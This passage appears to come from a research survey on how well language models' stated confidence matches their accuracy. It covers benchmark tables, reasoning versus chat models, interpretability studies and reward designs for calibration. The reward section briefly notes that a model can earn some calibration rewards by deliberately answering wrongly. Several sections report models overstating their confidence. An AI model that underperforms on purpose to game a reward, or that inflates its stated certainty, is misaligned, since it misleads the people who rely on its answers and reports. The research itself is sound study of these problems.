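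Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table shows averages over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
| HaluEval | Rating answers supplied by the dataset | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 points |
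| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 points |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |

The overall figures depend on the mix of questions. If each question set counts equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%, but the models would have appeared underconfident if tested only on SciQ and SAT-EN.

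The LSAT-AR results show that how hard a question is depends on the model. Four models got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven got 29% to 45% right but averaged 78% confidence. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence.

In HaluEval, the models rated ready-made answers instead of answering questions themselves. About half of the answers were deliberately false, and the prompt presented them all as the model's own. The "accuracy" of 52.1% is the share of these answers that were true. HaluEval therefore measures how readily a model endorses an answer, and the models varied widely, with o3 averaging 54% confidence and Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 96%.

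The prompts may also have contributed to the pattern. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models had to divide 100% among the options, which tends to lower confidence in the chosen one. On BoolQ, they gave a single number. Dividing the percentage could explain some of the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN, but it can't explain why LSAT-AR had the largest overconfidence.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex, an age the person has reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within the margin. In the paper's sample exchange, the question is about an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a margin of five years, and the model guesses 78 with 35% confidence.

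The researchers calculate the true chance from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age i, the tables give the probability q(i) that someone who reaches that age dies within the year. If the person has reached age a, the model guesses k and the margin is r, the true chance is the sum of

S(i) × q(i)

over every age i from k − r to k + r. Here S(i) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, which is (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1)).

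Suppose a man has reached 90, and a model must guess his age at death to within one year. Assume, for illustration, that the death rates at ages 90 to 94 are 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. A guess of 93 is right if he dies at 92, 93 or 94. His chance of reaching 92 is 0.84 × 0.82, or 0.689, so his chance of dying at 92 is 0.689 × 0.20, or 0.138. The same steps give 0.121 for 93 and 0.103 for 94. These add up to a 36% chance that the guess is right, so a model that stated 50% would be overconfident by 14 points.

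In this example the best guess is 91, which has a 45% chance of being within a year. The researchers measure how easy a question is by the best possible guess's chance of being that close. This chance averages 56.8% over the whole set, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%. These ten models guessed ages almost as well as anyone could, so differences in their calibration come almost entirely from the percentages they stated.

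The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% with the one-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% with the 20-year margin, where the true chance was 92.0%. From the hardest level to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by 46.

### Errors without boasting

The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. According to Michael and colleagues, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This explanation doesn't require any tendency to overstate confidence.

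Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 easy questions right and 50% of 100 hard ones. It can tell whether a question is easy or hard only three times out of four. Of the 100 questions it judges easy, 75 are easy and 25 are hard, so it gets 80 right. Of the 100 it judges hard, it gets 60 right. If it states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

Sorting the same answers by their actual difficulty shows that the model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hard questions, it states 80% a quarter of the time and 60% otherwise, an average of 65%, but gets 50% right. On the easy questions, it states 75% on average and gets 90% right. A researcher who tested it on the hard half alone would find an ECE of 0.15 and conclude that the model was overconfident in general.

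Many claims that models are "systematically" overconfident rest on tests like that hard half. Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, for example, include only questions that at least one model had failed. Overconfidence on these tests matters to anyone who uses a model for such questions, but it is weak evidence of a general tendency to overstate confidence. Better evidence would be overconfidence that remains when averaged over the full range of questions people ask, because errors from noise alone would cancel out over that range.

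LifeEval suggests that some models tend to overstate their confidence. On average, the chat models stated 66.5% when the true chance was 52.8%, while the reasoning models stated 53.5% when it was 54.2%. Noise in judging difficulty also doesn't explain this test's results well, because each question states the margin, so a model doesn't need to estimate whether being within one year is harder than being within 20. If its percentage barely changes between margins, the problem is probably in how it turns what it knows into a number.

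Michael and colleagues also doubt that noise is the whole explanation. A model can lack a relevant fact without any sign that the fact is missing, and this makes it overconfident, not just imprecise.

Models detect some difficulties more readily than others. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt them most on the problems they had rated easy.

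*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after reasoning for several kinds of error. When models hallucinated an answer, their confidence averaged 84% before reasoning and 76% after. Confidence was lowest when the reasoning itself failed. This suggests that models are better at detecting when their reasoning is going wrong than when they have made up a fact.

### Reasoning models and chat models

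The next table shows the LifeEval results for each model. The slope measures how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. It is about 0 if stated confidence follows the true chance and about 1 if confidence ignores difficulty. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, which judged all the replies including its own, found strong evidence that a reply used actual values from the life tables.

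| Model | Type | True chance | Stated | ECE | Slope | Used table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
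| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

The average ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly lowered it as the questions got harder.

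Three of the reasoning models often seem to have recalled the life tables. Adding up recalled death rates is a good way to answer these questions, but it wouldn't help where no table exists. The two Claude reasoning models showed almost no sign of using this method, yet both had a lower ECE than every chat model.

The reasoning models' advantage was much smaller on most of the other datasets. Average ECE was 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on BoolQ, 0.14 and 0.16 on SAT-EN, and 0.06 and 0.07 on SciQ. On SAT-EN, o3 was underconfident by 22 points, consistent with its tendency to state low confidence.

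Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reach a less favourable conclusion about reasoning models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets. All four got more than 90% right on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, an older science test, and looked well calibrated there. On StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA they were overconfident, and often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

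For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five sets was −1, as one would expect from a model that states roughly the same high confidence on every set. Claude's was −0.69, so it adjusted its confidence somewhat more. This is the hard-easy effect again. It is consistent with the LifeEval results because Mei and colleagues compared reasoning models with perfect calibration, while Michael and colleagues compared them with chat models. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model and still be much too confident about graduate-level science.

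*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison. It paired each of six reasoning models with a chat model of the same family and size, about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. However, the paper reports identical scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set of results is probably a copying error.

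Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its chat counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning help by editing one model's reasoning and having the model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, state its answer and confidence from the edited text. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.042 with the full reasoning. Cutting the passage in which it discussed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Cutting the alternatives it had considered and the places where it had changed its approach raised ECE to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Reasoning that only supports the final answer therefore did not improve calibration, which fits the earlier finding that prompts for several guesses reduce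 overconfidence.

Chat models can also benefit from this exploratory reasoning. With three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

The benefits of reasoning are less consistent when a model doesn't know the answer. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared chat models with versions trained to reason. On competition mathematics, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B got 66% right, compared with 10% for the chat version, and its ECE was 51 points lower. Nearly all of the drop in ECE could come from the higher accuracy. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 27 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, but its accuracy was only 20 points higher, so the confidence percentages it stated must have improved too.

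On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed at about 5% to 7% for the smaller models, and most of the reasoning versions were calibrated about as well as the chat versions or worse. The reasoning versions also declined to answer far less often. Across two sets of factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter chat model declined 2,492 times, while its two reasoning counterparts declined 76 and 63 times. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515.

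### Whether longer reasoning helps

The evidence that longer reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Yoon and colleagues interrupted reasoning models at intervals and found that their calibration generally improved steadily as they reasoned. But calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers added the word "Wait" to force the models past their natural stopping point. The length of the reasoning may matter less than whether it still produces something new.

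Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced the ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, where thinking can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made them more confident, which raised the ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

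Two other papers claim that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but neither is strong evidence about confidence in a model's own answers. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) showed models statements from UN climate reports and asked how much confidence experts had expressed in each one. With larger thinking budgets, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to overestimate the experts' confidence. A model could make that error while being suitably unsure of its own guess.

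*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning length on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 47 trick questions. The model's ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, so its calibration improved, although the title suggests it worsened. The paper also reports that the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every level. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

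Reasoning also has mixed effects on whether a model declines a question that has no answer. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a video benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions with thinking on. But under the standard prompt, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the ordinary version. Reducing the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its calibration score.

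### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues' study of open conjectures collected forecasts of whether the model could solve a problem. *CALIBER* distinguishes this kind of estimate from confidence in a finished answer.

The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The list was to include only conjectures that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half somewhat better known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability, then worked on them until September 1 with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself that checked the results.

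The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight were no longer open when the model made its forecasts, including two that it had solved while compiling the list. Three were not clear true-or-false statements, and for two others the model's answer exploited a condition missing from the wording. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 implied that it would resolve about 54. It resolved nine, with computer-checked proofs, though some of the proofs assume known geometric results.

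| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high at every level, but they ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or more, it resolved four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). The ranking might help a mathematician choose where to spend computing time.

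The evidence for the ranking is weak, however. Five of the nine solutions came from two families of related problems. When the researchers accounted for such relationships, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also don't report how much effort the model put into each conjecture, so it may have resolved more of the highly rated ones because it put more effort into them.

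A calibrated model wouldn't become overconfident just because it chose the conjectures itself. Some problems that look solvable won't be, but its stated confidence would already account for that. In the example with easy and hard questions, the 100 questions that looked easy included 25 hard ones, so the model stated 80% instead of 90%, and it would still be right 80% of the time if tested on only those 100. Choosing questions by the model's stated confidence doesn't introduce the bias that comes from choosing questions it got wrong.

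A model will be overconfident if it doesn't allow for mistaking hard problems for promising ones. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 promising problems and a 2% chance of solving each of 900 others. It recognises 70 of the promising problems but mistakes 90 of the others for promising ones, and it gives all 160 a 60% chance. It will solve about 44 of them, or 27%. This error grows as promising problems become rarer.

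The failures Khaitan and colleagues describe fit this account. The model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as if it were most of a proof. The one conjecture it rated at 90% depended on inequalities it couldn't establish, and one it rated at 85% depended on the signs of two expressions.

Because of the 50% threshold, we also don't know how the model would have rated other conjectures. It might have been accurate, or even too pessimistic, about those it would have given a 10% chance, so its overconfidence across all open conjectures could be much smaller than the 51 points on these 87. The request may also have raised the forecasts. A model that knew of only 20 conjectures above the threshold could still fill the list by writing "50%" next to 80 more, and nearly half of the 87 forecasts were below 60%. Asking for forecasts on a list drawn up by mathematicians, with no minimum probability,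 would avoid both problems.

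## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

A model may state a bad confidence percentage because it has no information about whether its answer is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when writing the number. Researchers can't tell which from the text alone, so several teams have studied the model's internal computation. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the work uses open-weight models, mostly small ones.

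### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single token. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into probabilities for the next token. The activations at a token can't depend on anything that follows it.

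A linear probe, such as the one Lin and colleagues trained on embeddings in 2022, predicts a property from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it changes the probe's prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists this as the main weakness of probes.

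To find what causes a model's stated confidence, researchers change its activations and observe how the output changes. One method, patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can hide the answer from the model, which makes its stated confidence drop sharply, and then copy back the original activations at a single token. If the confidence partly recovers, those activations contained information that the stated confidence depends on.

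Steering adds a direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v.

Here v is often the average activation for answers with high stated confidence minus the average for answers with low stated confidence, and α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Steering can show that a direction changes the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

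### Storing confidence after the answer

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could do so as soon as it finishes its answer and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by an instruction to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon. Gemma's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

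The line break comes before the request, so its activations can't reflect the request. Steering at the line break still changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests the information reaches the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one layer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

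To test whether the line break carried confidence in the answer or the answer's content, the team swapped its activations between questions. When a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no comparable shift.

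When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer, the stated level changed only about 10% of the time, no more than in a control. They take this as ruling out a calculation made on request, but another of their tests leaves some room for one. When they stopped every token after the answer from drawing on it, the stated level changed 70% of the time, and when they exempted the line break, it still changed 40% of the time. Other tokens, possibly including the words of the request, must therefore gather some information from the answer. The researchers describe storage as the dominant route but not the only one.

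In these tests, Gemma also read its answer in the prompt instead of generating it. The prompt presented the text as Gemma's earlier answer, which may have encouraged an evaluation that wouldn't happen in an ordinary reply.

The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B and partly for the reasoning model Magistral Small. Patching and swapping at the line break worked in Magistral, but replacing its activations there with an average had no effect. The team attributes this to the reasoning text, which also carries information about confidence and so gives the model another source to draw on. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left little variation to study.

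### More than token probabilities

Gemma's stated confidence was not just a readout of its token confidence. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and their minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. (A differently tuned probe in the same paper explained about 75% from the activations alone, so 38% may be too low.)

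These percentages come from probes, so they show only correlation, but the interventions provide causal support. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, did not affect stated confidence. It should have if Gemma drew its confidence from the signal that selects the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a "sophisticated" self-evaluation, but it was no better at finding errors than the average token log-probability (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75). The additional information in stated confidence could include things that have little to do with correctness, such as how familiar a topic is.

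### A signal for accuracy and another for the number

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked how likely it was to solve it, without letting it try. The stated number was therefore a forecast, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), rather than confidence in a finished answer.

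The model attempted each question 50 times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of attempts it got right. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, explained up to 55% of the variance in this accuracy. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal.

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, the cosine for the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. With 4,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the probes were hardly more alike than random directions would be.

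Comparing one pair of directions can miss a relationship spread over many. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the stated confidence remained 96% to 99% as predictable as before. This is better evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately, though it is still correlational.

The relationship also depends on the method used to find the directions. When the researchers used differences between averages instead of probes, the cosine reached 0.26 with the prompt for confidence alone and fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a confidence and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but that explanation doesn't fit their set-up well, because the request for confidence comes first in the printed prompt and they took the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

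They used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On competition mathematics, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

Most of these gains come from the probe. It was trained on questions with known accuracy, and its predictions were then corrected using a further set of questions. Steering only made the model write these predictions, which a program could have printed directly. The scores are also hard to compare with results for single answers, because they measure the average of 50 stated percentages against the share of 50 attempts that were right.

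The steering direction may represent following an instruction to write a low number, rather than the doubt a model has without such an instruction. To get a wide range of percentages, the researchers added notes to the prompt, one of which told the model to state less than 20 on most problems. Steering did change the percentages, and Mistral's average on mathematics ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on the steering strength.

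Miao and Ungar conclude that models are poorly calibrated because they fail to read out knowledge they have, not because they lack it. Their results support the readout failure better than they rule out missing knowledge. The probe left almost half of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and some of that variance may depend on information the models don't have.

### Ten components that raise the number

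In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and then give a confidence from 0 to 99. For each answer that was wrong but confident, they substituted the correct answer and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply and traced the fall to particular attention heads and MLP blocks.

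In Qwen, nearly all of the ten most important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the layers. Llama's top ten included two attention heads in the middle layers and some early blocks that had no effect when changed alone. In both models, at least eight of the top ten on one set of questions were also in the top ten on each of the other two sets.

It seems odd that a correct answer should lower a model's confidence, so the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen. In their example, the model had answered "architect" when asked Henry Feilden's occupation.

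| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

The fall was about the same whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model chose, and that whether it is true has little effect on them. That fits Kim and Kang's finding that models were about as confident in their own wrong answers as in correct ones.

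However, this result is partly due to how the researchers selected cases, because they set aside the answers for which the truth raised the model's confidence. When they analysed those answers separately, the top ten components included none of the original ten. Qwen may therefore have other components that do respond to the truth. The results only show how confidence arises in one kind of error.

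The team then intervened on the top ten components while the models stated their confidence, this time on all the questions. They either replaced the components' output with an average or steered it away from high confidence. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of Platt scaling, a simple correction that fits an S-shaped curve to stated confidence using questions with known answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Replaced by average | Best steering | Platt scaling |
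|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA (trivia) | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU (exams) | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Changing ten components clearly lowered the models' stated confidence, so those components have a causal role in it. The lower ECE is weaker evidence that they are a specific source of overconfidence, because the models got most of the trivia and search questions wrong, and almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration. Platt scaling improved calibration more in all four cases without changing the model.

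Stronger steering could also make a model's stated confidence less informative. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that its confidence scores became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the three accounts meet

In all three studies, changing activations in the middle or later layers could change the stated number. Kumaran's team and Miao and Ungar also agree that a model contains information that its stated confidence doesn't convey. A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), found that the activations just after an answer helped predict whether the model would detect an error, even after accounting for its stated confidence. These activations also predicted which errors the model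 could correct, which neither stated confidence nor token probabilities could do.

Kumaran's team interprets the stated confidence as the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while Zhao's team attributes it to components that hardly respond to whether the answer is true. Both can be right, because a model can evaluate an answer inaccurately, and Zhao's team examined only confident errors. The teams also studied models of different sizes. Gemma 3 27B, which Kumaran's team used, is about nine times the size of the two models in which Zhao's team made most of its measurements.

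Miao and Ungar's experiments can't answer this question, because their models had not yet given an answer to evaluate. Their evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are separate is also the least causal of the three. They showed that steering one direction changes the stated confidence, but not that the model doesn't use the other direction when it states its confidence without steering.

Kumaran's team has the strongest causal evidence, because several kinds of intervention had an effect at one token but not at the next. They also checked whether they had pushed Gemma into an unnatural state. They report that the activations stayed within the normal range, although by their own figures the stronger steering went slightly outside it. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because equally large changes at the next token had no effect.

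None of the three studies tested a leading closed model, and most of their questions had short factual answers. The results may not apply to a model that reasons for several pages and discusses its doubts along the way.

### Whether models act on their confidence

An internal confidence signal would matter more if it also affected what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice. GPT-4o first had to answer every question. It was then given the same questions with an option to decline, and it declined 56.6% of the time. Its token confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of which questions it declined than their difficulty or subject.

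The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

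This experiment may partly create the effect it measures. The steering direction came from comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions where that preference was weaker. Adding that direction should change how often Gemma declines, whatever the preference normally depends on. The confidence measure used to divide the effect also includes the probability of declining, so it overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain.

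Stated confidence is a more independent test because the models gave it in a separate step. For all four models studied, it helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. But it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. Token confidence showed no reliable difference between the two. The result for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence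 changed the later decisions.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence measures a model's readiness to stand by its answer more than its chance of being right. But a noisy estimate of correctness could produce a similar pattern. If the model used the same estimate to state its confidence and to decide whether to stand by its answer, errors in the estimate would affect both, so they would match each other better than either matched the answer's correctness. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness, a result that shared errors would also produce.

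*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to longer reasoning. It studied three models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one answer but kept returning to it, with an average of about eight proposals per run. The researchers asked the model for a confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and found the direction that separated high from low replies.

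Steering along this direction changed how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "Wait". In Qwen3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability of such a word by 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22. A direction taken from the difference between final and earlier proposals changed this probability about as effectively, but it barely changed the stated confidence. Steering towards high confidence from the middle of a run also shortened the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

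Without steering, the link between stated confidence and stopping was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a single run. Steering along the confidence direction can make a reasoning model stop or continue, but the model's stated confidence explains little about when it normally stops.

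## Training with rewards for calibrated confidence

In 2022, Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would be a more principled way to teach calibration than their fixed labels, because a reward can depend on whether each answer is right. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning on chat and reasoning models, but the usual rewards ignore the confidence percentage a model states or favour a high one. Researchers have since designed rewards that are highest when the percentage is accurate. A model can also earn some of these rewards by answering wrongly on purpose.

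### Why ordinary rewards leave models overconfident

Under RLVR, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. The reward is also the same whether the model writes 10% or 100% after its guess, so the model has no incentive to raise or lower its stated confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Afterward, the model stated confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, training barely changed its accuracy (53.3% before and 53.9% after) but raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46.

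RLHF can raise stated confidence more directly. People can't rate every reply during training, so developers train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a stated confidence changes that score. They took pairs of replies in which one was better, and added a line with a random confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the reply was the worse of its pair. A worse reply isn't always false, so high confidence in it may sometimes be right. But a chat model trained with a reward model that favors any confident reply will learn to write high numbers.

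Results from two pairs of chat models fit this explanation. On common-sense questions, the versions without preference training used a wide range of confidence scores, while the versions with preference training mostly used the highest scores.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs to know the right answers. One trains the reward model further, so that it scores the better reply higher when it comes with high confidence and the worse reply higher when it comes with low confidence. On GSM8K, this reduced the ECE of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The other repair keeps the reward model but changes the reward to

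r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score for the reply without its confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence adds to the reward if the reply scores above average and subtracts from it otherwise.

Both repairs improved calibration over ordinary RLHF, but the second reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is always highest at either 0% or 100%. It trains a model to separate good replies from bad ones, but not to state intermediate confidences such as 70%.

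### Penalties for wrong answers

In their 2025 paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a chance p of being right earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average if it answers. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the test must therefore set L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

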